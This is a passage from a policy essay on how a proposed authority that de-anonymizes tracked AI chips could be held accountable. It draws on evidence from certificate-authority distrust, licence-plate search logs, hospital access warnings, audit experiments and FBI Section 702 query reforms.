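Browser makers have used this power repeatedly. Most of them rejected DigiNotar's certificates in 2011, and the company went bankrupt that September. In 2015 Google found in the logs that Symantec, then one of the largest authorities, had issued certificates for google.com without permission. More violations came to light in 2017, and by October 2018 Chrome had stopped trusting Symantec's old certificates altogether. According to Cloudflare, Chrome and Mozilla decided to reject certificates Entrust issued after November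 2024 because they doubted it was following the security rules. Chrome made the same decision about certificates Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock issued after July 2025.

A cut-off date like Entrust's punishes the authority but spares its existing customers, whose websites keep working until their certificates expire. Entrust responded by arranging for a competitor, SSL.com, to help it keep supplying certificates. Fina received a lighter penalty. Chrome, Apple and Mozilla had never trusted it by default, so they had no trust to withdraw, and Microsoft quickly blocked the twelve certificates but not Fina itself.

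Nobody would have quite this power over a chip opening authority. The trustees come closest, since three of the five could block any opening by refusing to take part. A single trustee who resigned in protest couldn't block one, because four would remain. Refusing would also do more harm than dropping a certificate authority. Google loses little when it drops one of many, but if three trustees stopped work, every smuggling investigation would end, including the legitimate ones.

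A narrower penalty, like Entrust's, would be more credible. The trustees could refuse new requests from the office that broke the rules and continue to serve the others. Their founding agreement should list the findings that trigger a suspension, such as a forged order or an unexplained opening, and specify who can lift it. Otherwise the trustees would have to argue about the penalty while the government was pressing them to carry on. But if one government can give orders to three trustees, it can forbid the suspension.

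Chip manufacturers have the technical means to punish an authority. Nvidia could release firmware that encrypts a chip's number under another authority's key, which would cut off the old authority from all later reports. But Nvidia needs export licences from the department it would be punishing, whereas browser makers don't depend on certificate authorities in this way. A foreign government could order operators on its territory to block the reports, but the exporting country could then stop chip sales to them.

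### What reporters found in police search logs

Licence-plate cameras are closer to chip tracking, because officials use them to find out where a particular person has been. Flock Safety owns the largest American network, with more than 120,000 cameras that record 20 billion plates a month. Police can search it without a warrant. Each search leaves a log entry with the officer's name, the time, the plate and a stated reason, and journalists and residents have obtained many of these logs through public-records requests.

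In 2025 the logs led to a quick official response in Illinois. 404 Media's *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows* reported that local police were searching the network on behalf of federal immigration authorities. 404 Media also found that a Texas sheriff's search for a woman who had had an abortion covered more than 83,000 cameras. Illinois law forbids sharing plate data for either purpose. *Illinois license plate cameras used illegally by out-of-state police, Giannoulias says* (Adams, 2025) reports that state officials then counted 262 immigration-related searches of one suburb's system in about three and a half months. They also found unlawful searches by 46 out-of-state agencies, and told Flock to block out-of-state agencies from the suburb's system.

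All four steps worked. Reporters read the logs, a clear law made it easy to see that the searches were wrong, the officers' stated reasons provided the proof, and a state official could give Flock instructions. But the remedy was incomplete. Two months later, according to Capitol Fax (2025), a state audit found that US Customs and Border Protection had also accessed Illinois data, and Flock paused its federal pilot programmes.

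#### "Investigation", dots and "la la la la"

The Illinois finding depended on officers typing "immigration" when they meant it, but many officers typed almost nothing. Wisconsin Examiner's *Waukesha Sheriff's Flock Cameras Raise Questions* (2025) describes a national sample of 11.4 million searches over six months. Officers typed only "investigation" for 1.65 million of them, or about 14.5%, and only dots for another 22,743. In Norfolk, Virginia, three entries ("cj", "stolen" and "inv") accounted for nearly a third of 230,000 searches. One officer there repeatedly typed "la la la la" and nobody noticed, according to Institute for Justice's *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026), a list kept by a law firm that is suing the city over its cameras.

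Vague reasons also defeat automatic checks. In June 2025 Flock introduced a filter that excludes Illinois cameras when the stated reason for a search is illegal there. The ACLU of Maine, a civil-liberties group, says the filter doesn't work, because an officer can enter "investigation" as the reason instead.

Recording a precise reason doesn't help if no rule defines which reasons are acceptable. School police in Buford, Georgia, ran more than 375 searches to check whether pupils lived in the district, and openly recorded that purpose. EFF, the digital-rights group that found the entries, considers the searches a serious invasion of privacy (EFF, 2026), while the school district defends them. A chip court would need a published list of permitted grounds, or people reading its records would have the same argument about each order.

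#### Officers who searched for people they knew

The Washington Post's *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool* (2026) counts at least 50 officers whom authorities have charged with or accused of misusing plate readers. In 26 cases, investigators said the officers had spied on wives, girlfriends, former partners, those partners' new partners or women they wanted to meet.

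A Georgia police chief looked up his former girlfriend and her daughter about 600 times. The log recorded every search, but the woman couldn't get the records while the searches continued, and a judge denied her a restraining order because she lacked evidence. State investigators arrested the chief three months later. In Idaho, the attorney general decided not to charge a sheriff who had repeatedly searched for his wife's car. The log showed the searches, but the sheriff said he had been testing the system. Misusing the system wasn't a separate crime in Idaho, though at least eight states have made it a separate crime.

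Outsiders often noticed misuse before the police did. Holmes (2026), in *More Wisconsin communities are dropping Flock*, describes three cases where we know who discovered the misuse. A supervisor's audit exposed one officer, and victims reported the other two officers, one of whom was a detective who had helped investigate the other. According to van Pelt, in *Sunlight for the Surveillers*, residents of Joplin, Missouri, found a suspected stalker in published logs after the police department had missed the pattern for fourteen months. Van Pelt is a committed opponent of Flock and runs Have I Been Flocked, the website that published the logs.

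### What changed after people started reading

In August 2026 only about a quarter of the agencies using Flock had switched on its tool for spotting suspicious searches. Police chiefs who did look found cases quickly. Albany, Georgia, fired five officers after the tool flagged their searches. WSB-TV reported that internal investigators in Hall County, also in Georgia, reviewed 758 searches and found 85 (11%) suspicious, and that the sheriff referred seven cases for possible charges. The 11% rate probably doesn't apply to all searches, because Flock's audit had already picked out irregularities.

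An investor in Flock told The Washington Post that the known cases were "an infinitesimally small number" compared with the number of officers. The Institute for Justice has since listed 197 incidents, which include wrongful stops and other errors as well as snooping. Dozens of them date from July to September 2026, when many agencies were auditing their logs. The earlier count was probably low because few people had checked the logs.

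Agencies and Flock then changed their rules. In Gwinnett County, Georgia, officers must now ask a supervisor to run each search, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Inside the Gwinnett County police audit that exposed license plate data abuse*. *Flock Safety says it will totally be better* (Rankin and Lauer, 2026) reports that by 1 January 2027 Flock will require every police customer to use the audit tool and to enter a case code before each search. The standard storage period will fall from 30 days to seven. More than 50 agencies or local governments had cancelled, suspended or rejected contracts or switched off their cameras since the start of 2026. *Flock lays off 28% of staff, announces anti-abuse camera tech* (DiRienzo, 2026) reports that Flock announced the staff cuts on 2 December after slower growth. Lost contracts may have contributed to the 28% cut.

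#### Less informative logs

Flock and the police also reacted by limiting what the logs reveal. Since 11 December 2025, the logs a police department sees of outside agencies' searches of its cameras no longer include officers' names or licence plates, according to a police reply quoted in Have I Been Flocked's *Flock Decides Cops Can't Be Trusted with Cop Data*. 404 Media's *Police Told to Be ‘as Vague as Permissible’* reported that a police intelligence centre near Houston advised officers to be "as vague as permissible" about their reasons for searches.

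They had some grounds for concern, because several police departments had released logs without removing the plate numbers, which exposed active investigations across the country. Van Pelt's website made 2.3 million plates searchable, according to 404 Media's *Police Unmask Millions of Surveillance Targets Because of Flock Redaction Error*. But Holmes points out that Flock is now hiding the fields that let the public discover misconduct.

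A chip log made of commitments wouldn't leak this way, but officials might still write vaguer orders if they knew outsiders would eventually read them. To prevent that, the court would have to reject any order that didn't name the suspected breach and the evidence for it. A menu of standard reasons, which Flock has also introduced, makes entries easier to count. But it may also make liars harder to catch, since the officer who typed "la la la la" would now have to choose a plausible reason.

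Sources also disagree about whether Flock's log entries stay the same. In *Milwaukee police audit shows Flock camera uses, possible misuse*, a company representative told FOX6 that Flock had "an immutable audit log" from the first day. In *The More the Logs Change, the More the Oversight Stays the Same*, Van Pelt compared successive copies of the public log from West Des Moines, Iowa, in spring 2026. From one copy to the next, 3 to 7% of the entries for the same dates had been replaced by an equal number of different ones.

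Each comparison covers only three to eight entries, and van Pelt accepts that the software may be combining several inconsistent databases. The logs that police auditors use may also be more stable. Anyone could have settled the question quickly if the logs had signed tree heads and consistency proofs.

### Estonia shows people their own entries

Have I Been Flocked detected misuse because people recognise their own licence plates. An auditor who sees that an officer searched for one car 180 times may suspect misuse, but the car's owner may know at once that the officer is an ex-boyfriend.

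Estonia's government provides this kind of access itself. Citizens can use the *data tracker* on the state portal to see which institutions have looked up their data in the participating registers, when, and for what purpose. Patients can also see who has opened their electronic health records. Someone who finds an entry they can't explain can ask the institution for its reasons and can complain to the data-protection authority, which can impose penalties.

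Estonia's tracker covers only registers that have joined it, and it leaves out queries that the law keeps secret, such as those in some criminal investigations. Most chip de-anonymizations would also be secret at first, so an operator could see the record, as Estonians can, only after the seal ended. The operator would then need somewhere to complain, such as the data-protection authority. The court that approved the order would be a poor choice to hear a complaint that it did so carelessly, so an independent inspector would be better.

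### Is publication enough?

Hicks's survey of transparency logs collects the arguments against expecting much from publication. Amitai Etzioni, a sociologist, found little evidence that publication holds anyone to account by itself. Citizens don't have the time or skill to analyse what governments release, so publication can supplement regulation but can't replace it. In England, the government replaced formal audits of local authorities with a duty to publish datasets, and a study by Ferry and Eckersley found that this weakened accountability. A government could do the same with chips if it published a good log but closed the inspector's office. The study also found that in countries where official auditors are corrupt, published data can help people get around them.

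Hicks also argues that regulators are a weak audience, because they aren't the ones harmed and companies can treat fines as a business cost. Information that reaches the people affected may be more effective. In 2020 British schools cancelled exams, and an algorithm awarded grades that fitted each school's past results. The overall distribution of grades looked normal, but pupils could compare their grades with their teachers' predictions and see who had lost out. The government soon dropped the algorithm.

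Logs can make inspection cheaper and evidence stronger. Britain's surveillance inspectors visit a limited number of offices, and Hicks suggests that logs could let them check far more. A signed entry is also harder to dispute than a witness's memory, if a court will admit it. The court will want to know who created the record, whether anyone could have changed it, and how it was stored. For chips, the operators' home courts may have to answer these questions, so the governments involved should agree on the form of the evidence before the first dispute.

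The certificate and camera cases support both sides. Fina's certificates were public for 18 months without consequences. The log recorded about 13 months of searches by the Georgia police chief, but his former girlfriend couldn't see the entries at the time. Neither the published certificates nor the stored log entries had any effect until somebody looked at them. Proof was then easy. Fina had signed the certificates itself and admitted the error within a day, and Hall County's investigators could identify 85 suspicious searches without interviewing every deputy. The log was weakest as evidence of motive, as the Idaho case shows, and an investigator still had to do most of the work of establishing it.

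A chip log has an advantage over both because it is short enough to read in full. Flock's customers run far too many searches for anyone to read, but a chip inspector could review a year's 480 openings in twelve weeks, spending an hour on each. The inspector would need access to the sealed orders, a legal duty to read all of them, and the right to trigger a suspension by the trustees without the agency's permission.

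## Whether recorded access deters misuse

An inspector who reads every opening will catch some misuse after it has happened, but it would be better if officials didn't misuse the key because they expected to be caught. Kohlweiss and Miers base their design for accountable tracing on this idea. They argue that nobody needs to stop the authorities from abusing their position, because "merely detecting if they do it, serves as a deterrent for mass surveillance", but they assume this deterrent effect and don't try to prove it.

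The assumption covers only mass surveillance. An agency that traces a million chips runs a different risk from an investigator who looks up one company as a favour to a friend, so a log could deter one without deterring the other.

### When misuse pays

Suppose an official compares the benefit *B* of an improper opening with the penalty *S*. The official refrains if

*B* < *S* × *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃

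where *p*₁ is the chance that the opening reaches the log, *p*₂ is the chance that someone notices that a logged opening was improper, and *p*₃ is the chance that punishment follows once someone has noticed.

With illustrative chances of 0.99, 0.10 and 0.50, the product is just under 0.05, so the penalty has to be about 20 times as large as the benefit to deter misuse. If losing a job and a pension would cost the official $1 million, the expected penalty is $49,500, and a $50,000 bribe for the name of a chip's operator would be just worth taking.

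| | Logged | Noticed | Punished | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.50 | $49,500 |
| Perfect logging | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.50 | $50,000 |
| Firmer punishment | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.90 | $89,100 |
| Better reading | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.50 | $247,500 |
| A log that officials can often avoid | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | $15,000 |

Recording all openings instead of 99% of them adds $500 to the expected penalty, while raising the chance that someone notices to one half adds $198,000. The last row shows the risk if the trustees' machines didn't check the log.

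The model supports Kohlweiss and Miers's argument more strongly when the misuse is large. Suppose each of the 200 operators has only a 5% chance of checking its accounts properly. An official who traces one operator's chips has a 95% chance of escaping notice, but an agency that traces everyone's chips has a chance of only about 0.00004 (0.95 to the power of 200). So mass surveillance is the easiest kind of misuse to notice, and deterring it depends mainly on whether anybody can punish the agency.

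The model also leaves out that officials respond to the chance of punishment they perceive, which may be far from the real one, and that no threat deters a person who doesn't know they are breaking a rule. *Deterrence approach on the compliance with electronic medical records privacy policy* surveyed 303 staff at a large Taiwanese hospital and found that both the certainty and the severity of punishment predicted whether people intended to follow the privacy rules. That fits the model, but intentions reported in a questionnaire are weak evidence of what people do when they can easily open a neighbour's file.

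### An email the same night

The best direct evidence comes from an American hospital. In *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access*, Jiang, Culbertson and Bai (2022) studied 444 medical staff whom a monitoring system had caught opening patients' records without permission between January and July 2018. The hospital picked 219 of them at random and emailed them the same night to tell them it had identified them as having opened a record for no known work reason, and that this was a privacy violation. The other 225 received no email. The hospital punished nobody until the trial was over.

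Four of the warned employees (2%) made another improper visit during the trial, compared with 90 of the unwarned employees (40%). The unwarned group made 326 further improper visits.

The hospital kept equally complete logs of both groups, yet two in five of the unwarned staff offended again. In the model, *p*₁ was the same for everyone, and the email changed what staff believed about *p*₂. The email cost almost nothing and reduced repeat offending by about 95%.

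The evidence for the 95% figure has several weaknesses. The trial covered one hospital for seven months and measured only repeat offences, so it doesn't show how many people the monitoring system deterred from a first one. Warned employees could have asked a colleague to look instead, which the system might have missed. Culbertson works for Protenus, which sells software for monitoring access to patient records. The paper's title page also calls the trial "nonrandomized" although the text describes random selection, and the methods section includes a sentence about Medicaid costs that seems to belong to another paper. Even so, the gap between 2% and 40% is too large to be due to chance, and errors like these probably wouldn't produce it.

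For chips, the equivalent would be a message from the inspector on the evening of an opening, asking the investigator to explain it. The effect would probably be smaller than at the hospital, where 313 of the 326 repeat visits were to the same patient's record as before, which suggests that staff kept checking on people they knew. An investigator who wants to know who owns a chip needs only one opening, so a warning that evening would come too late to protect that operator. It could still stop the investigator from following the chip from day to day or looking up the next company.

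### Auditors in villages and cameras on police

Benjamin Olken's *Monitoring Corruption* (2007) describes a larger experiment on how officials behave when they expect an audit. It covered more than 600 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public money. Olken arranged for some villages to be told before construction that the government would definitely audit them, instead of the usual 4% chance. Engineers later dug samples from the finished roads, estimated what they had really cost, and compared this with the villages' accounts. Guaranteeing an audit reduced the share of spending that was missing by about eight percentage points.

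That is a real effect, but a good deal of money still went missing even though the chance of an audit had risen 25-fold. Officials presumably knew that an audit would not necessarily lead to a conviction. Olken also invited more villagers to the meetings where officials accounted for the money, but this made little difference on average. That result gives some reason to doubt that the general public would police a chip log effectively.

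In Brazil, the federal government chose municipalities for audit by public lottery. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (2018), by Eric Avis, Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan, compared municipalities that had been audited before with those that hadn't. A past audit reduced later corruption by 8% and raised the chance of later legal action by 20%. In their model, most of the reduction comes from officials' fear of consequences other than losing an election, such as prosecution. *Audit Risk and Rent Extraction* (2018), by Yves Zamboni and Stephan Litschig, reported a larger effect from a separate Brazilian experiment, in which raising the yearly risk of an audit by about 20 percentage points cut the share of irregular purchases by about 15 points.

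Police body cameras are a test of recording with little extra review of the footage. Washington, D.C. gave cameras to roughly half of 2,224 officers, chosen at random. *A Randomized Control Trial Evaluating the Effects of Police Body-Worn Cameras* (David Yokum, Anita Ravishankar and Alexander Coppock, 2019) found no detectable effect on the use of force or on complaints from the public. Officers without cameras often worked beside officers who had them, which could have hidden some effect. But *Body-Worn Cameras' Effects on Police Officers and Citizen Behavior* (Cynthia Lum and colleagues, 2020), a review of some 30 evaluations, also found no consistent effect on most kinds of behaviour. It did find some sign that cameras reduce force when officers have little choice about switching them on.

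One possible explanation is that supervisors watch very little of the footage unless somebody complains, so cameras raise *p*₁ a lot and *p*₂ only a little. The model would then predict roughly what happened in Washington. Another is that an officer in a struggle isn't calculating anything.

### The FBI's searches for Americans

The closest case to secretly de-anonymizing chips is the FBI's use of Section 702, the American programme that collects foreigners' communications, including messages Americans send them. FBI staff can legally search the collection for an American's name, phone number or email address without a warrant, but only if the search is reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence.

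*A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (DOJ Office of the Inspector General, 2025) is the fullest account. The table's counts up to 2024 come from that review, and the latest come from ODNI's 2026 statistical report.

| Twelve months to November | Search terms about Americans | Change | New rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 | | Staff must already give a reason, usually from a menu |
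| 2021 | 2,964,643 | +248% | From summer, searches skip Section 702 data unless the user opts in, and a lawyer approves batches of 100 or more; from autumn, staff write the reason themselves |
| 2022 | 119,383 | −96% | Senior approval for searches about politicians and journalists |
| 2023 | 57,094 | −52% | Escalating penalties for careless searches; a lawyer approves every batch |
| 2024 | 5,518 | −90% | From April, a lawyer approves every search about an American and the Justice Department audits it |
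| 2025 | 7,413 | +34% | The FBI starts recording a search tool that it had missed |

The government began publishing the FBI's figures in 2022, and by 2024 they had fallen by more than 99% from their peak. The details don't support the conclusion that transparency caused the drop.

#### How much of the fall is real

Part of the fall from 2021 occurred because that year was unusual. One investigation into foreign hackers who were targeting American infrastructure accounted for most of that year's increase. The fall from 2020 to 2022 was 86%.

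The counting rules exaggerate the changes too. Staff can run many searches at once as a *batch*, and if one name in a batch of 50 belongs to an American, the FBI counts all 50 as searches about Americans. When staff run fewer batches, the total therefore falls by more than the number of Americans searched for does.

The FBI also changed how it counts searches. It originally reported up to 3.4 million for 2021 and about 200,000 for 2022, including repeats. It now counts each search term once, however often staff use it, which gives 119,383 for 2022 and 57,094 for 2023. Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics*, which argues for a warrant requirement, gives the old figure for 2022 alongside the new figure for 2023. It mentions the new method, but a reader could easily take the whole difference for a fall in searching. The table uses the new method throughout.

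#### Why publication can't take the credit

The biggest fall in FBI searches of Section 702 data came before the public had seen any figures. In June and August 2021, the FBI changed its software so that ordinary searches no longer included this data by default. Staff previously had to opt out, and many searched the data without intending to or realizing it. The surveillance court compared three months after the change with three months earlier that year, and wrote in April 2022 that the new default was the "only apparent explanation" for the fall. The first year accounted for 96% of the fall between 2021 and 2024.

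Publishing the search counts may have helped later. Congress was debating them when it tightened the law in April 2024, and the number of searches fell by another 90% that year. But a lawyer's approval and a full audit were introduced at the same time, so nobody can separate the effects. The Inspector General did not try to measure the effect of any single reform, and reported that neither the FBI nor the Justice Department had analysed why searches fell. ODNI credits technical and policy controls along with "individual caution".

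The share of reviewed searches that failed the legal test is a better measure of misuse than the total. That share fell from about 9.4% in 2021 to 3.1% in 2022 and under 1% in the year after April 2024. In that last year, Justice Department lawyers reviewed 9,089 searches labelled as being about Americans, counting repeats, and found that 68 failed, 37 of them only because someone had mistyped a name or number.

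#### Five years of being caught

The same history suggests that detection alone is not enough. Justice Department lawyers noticed a rising number of improper searches from about 2016. In 2018 the surveillance court found that the FBI's practice violated the Constitution. From 2019 staff had to record a reason, but in 2020 and 2021 they searched for people arrested at protests, members of Congress, and more than 19,000 donors to one congressional campaign. Overseers had been catching improper searches for about five years before the FBI made the changes that worked.

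This is limited evidence against Kohlweiss and Miers. The lawyers attributed many of the searches to "fundamental misunderstandings" of the rules, and detection can't deter people who think they are behaving properly. The lawyers and the court also knew about the searches but the people searched for did not, whereas accountable tracing would tell every operator whether its own chips had been traced.

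Since 2024, the FBI has had to notify members of Congress and their leaders when it searches for those members by name. It gave no such notices in the first year. The requirement may have deterred searches, but the law lets the FBI Director withhold a notice that would impede an investigation, so the lack of notices may be weak evidence of deterrence.

#### Few penalties, much fear

In June 2023 the FBI introduced penalties for careless searches. An employee found negligent for the first time loses access to the data until they retrain, and a third finding can lead to a misconduct investigation. By November 2024 the FBI had judged more than 800 cases. It found six employees negligent and referred one more for suspected intentional or reckless misconduct.

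Fewer than one case in a hundred ended in a penalty, which may be fair, since most were slips. Staff still talked about "FISA jail", after the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which includes Section 702. Some cases took months to decide, and the FBI could suspend an employee's access in the meantime, so the wait may have frightened people more than the decision. For a chip authority, this suggests that promptly questioning staff about every doubtful opening could deter misuse more than a severe penalty that almost nobody receives, but also that people who have done nothing wrong will be afraid.

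#### Searches that nobody counted

The figures for 2024 and 2025 omit some searches about Americans. FBI staff reading a foreign target's communications could use a filter to list everyone who had been in contact with the target, pick a name, and see that person's messages. If the person was an American, this was legally a search about an American, but the software didn't record it as one, so nobody gave a reason, asked a lawyer or audited the result.

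The Justice Department's lawyers cannot access the FBI's system themselves, and learned about the filter only in August 2024. They told the court promptly but took until early 2025 to conclude that using the filter counted as a search. The FBI then switched the filter off, and later restored a version that records each use. Some of the 34% rise in 2025 may therefore come from counting searches that were previously missed.

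The lawyers thought that most of the unrecorded searches would probably have passed the legal test, because each one narrowed a search that somebody had already made, but they had no search history to check. The Brennan Center, a legal policy group, describes the unrecorded searches as a systemic violation of the 2024 law. The true totals for 2024 and 2025 are unknown, as Just Security concludes. The effect on the trend is less clear, because nobody has said how long the filter had been in use. If it dates from before 2021, the earlier totals are too low as well.

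*Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026) reports an official compliance rate of 98.9%, but it too covers only searches that the FBI itself had identified as being about Americans. A chip authority could make the same mistake if its rules didn't count linking a chip's reports as an opening.

On 17 March 2026, the surveillance court approved the programme for another year but objected to tools that agencies had built for processing the raw data, according to The American Prospect (2026). The public learned this from The New York Times, not from the government. Congress let the statute lapse on 12 June (Masnick and Cushing, *backdoor searches*, Techdirt), but the court's approval allows the surveillance to continue until March 2027. Laperruque (2026), in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, argues that the government is breaking the law by keeping the court's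 criticism secret. The privacy group EPIC has sued for the release of what is presumably the same ruling. A court's criticism of how chips are de-anonymized could also stay secret if the agency that de-anonymized them decided when to publish the court's findings.

### Misuse that moves elsewhere

An official who fears the log may give up, or may find another way to get the same information. Olken saw signs of this in Indonesia, where less was stolen in villages that were certain to be audited, but more jobs went to officials' relatives. In Chile, auditors had more steps to check when an agency held an open auction than when it picked a supplier directly. María Paula Gerardino, Stephan Litschig and Dina Pomeranz found in *Distortion by Audit* that audits pushed agencies towards picking suppliers directly, which is less transparent.

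FBI staff also found ways to avoid giving a reason. Some ran a search and then used a workaround to read the results without entering one. One employee labelled an American as a foreigner for the same purpose. In September 2023 the FBI closed this loophole by making staff enter the reason before the search instead of afterwards. The trustees' machines would likewise require a reason before de-anonymizing a chip.

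The obvious way to avoid the log is to identify a chip through an outside source, such as an informant. An inspector could watch for this by counting how often the agency knows a chip's identity without having opened a report. If tip-offs normally identify 30 chips a year and the number rises to 90 after the inspector starts work, either informants are providing much more information or investigators are avoiding the log.

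Recorded reasons can also become vaguer, as they did with licence-plate searches, and they didn't help much in police departments that never read them. The FBI's experience is more encouraging. It made staff write their own reasons after the surveillance court doubted that picking one from a menu amounted to a statement of facts. FBI lawyers now review every written reason for a search about an American, and can follow up with the person who wrote it.

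### Openings that should have happened

Records can also deter proper use. Several FBI and Justice Department witnesses worried that staff had stopped making searches they should make, and might miss a threat. They described "audit fatigue" and colleagues who had decided that "the juice is not worth the squeeze". The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, reports that the federal privacy oversight board inferred from the falling numbers that the reforms deter unnecessary searches, but feared that the reforms had also made agents reluctant to run proper ones.

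The evidence for this is mostly second-hand. Staff who run searches told the DOJ Office of the Inspector General that they had heard of others who were reluctant to run them, but none said they were reluctant themselves. The record of batches of searches is stronger evidence. Staff ran about 50 batches in each quarter for most of 2022, but one or none in each of the three quarters after September 2023, when every batch began to need a lawyer's approval. Some of the batches they didn't run would surely have been legitimate.

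Some staff liked the paperwork. One field office had its lawyers approve every search, including those about foreigners, which the rules didn't require. Staff there said they appreciated the "top cover", meaning that a record made at the time protected them if anyone questioned the search later.

Just Security argues that a warrant requirement would remove the fear altogether, because the worst that could happen to an honest agent is that a judge refuses. This seems partly right, and the chip system already requires a court to approve each opening in advance. An investigator with a valid order would only have to worry about having misled the court. But a judge's approval doesn't reduce the paperwork, and some investigators would still decide that a single stray chip wasn't worth pursuing.

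A chip authority could at least check whether investigators are too cautious, which the FBI can't easily do. An inspector can count the anonymous reports from forbidden countries that nobody asked to open. If that number grows from 50 a year to 500 while orders to open reports fall, investigators are probably being too cautious.

### How well the evidence carries over to chips

| Evidence | What seems to carry over | What may not |
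|---|---|---|
| Hospital emails | A quick personal question works better than a silent log | Staff kept returning to one patient, while one opening is enough to identify a chip |
| Indonesian roads | Officials behave better if they know in advance that an auditor will check everything | The government wanted the money spent properly, but may want the chip's identity for itself |
| Brazilian audits | Fear of legal action matters | Prosecutors could act at once, while a sealed order delays them |
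| Washington cameras | A record that few people read may change little | Police often use force on the spur of the moment, while investigators plan an opening |
| FBI searches | Approval and full review can work inside a secret programme | Many bad searches were accidents that the trustees' machines would prevent anyway |

Recorded access is weakest as a deterrent when the government itself wants the misuse. In the hospital, the villages and the Brazilian towns, someone higher up wanted the rules followed. But if a minister asks the chip authority which foreign company is building a large cluster, the official who finds out can expect approval. Suppose this lowers the chance that noticed misuse is punished from 0.50 to 0.01. Even if the inspector notices half of all misuse, the overall chance of punishment in the model falls to about 0.005, and no improvement to the log or the inspector's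 reading can raise it above 0.01.

The remaining deterrent is harm to the country. Foreign operators who discovered the search might buy their chips elsewhere, and the trustees might suspend the agency. Kohlweiss and Miers may be right that these risks would deter mass surveillance, which would anger all 200 operators. The risks seem much less likely to deter a search that targets a single unpopular company, and none of the experiments tested anything similar.

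A chip authority couldn't tell from its own figures whether recording access deters misuse, because checking the logs more closely makes misuse look more common. Suppose a new inspector reduces improper de-anonymizations from 20 a year to 12 but raises the share detected from 10% to 50%. Known cases would rise from two to six, and a newspaper could reasonably report that misuse had tripled, even though it had fallen.

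Repeating the hospital trial wouldn't work either. Reliably detecting even an effect as large as the hospital's would take about 20 offenders in each group, and an authority that makes 480 openings a year would probably never have 40 offenders. Licence-plate networks would suit the experiment better because they have far more searches and offenders. A police department could randomly assign half of the officers it flags to receive a message the same night, then compare what the two groups do next.
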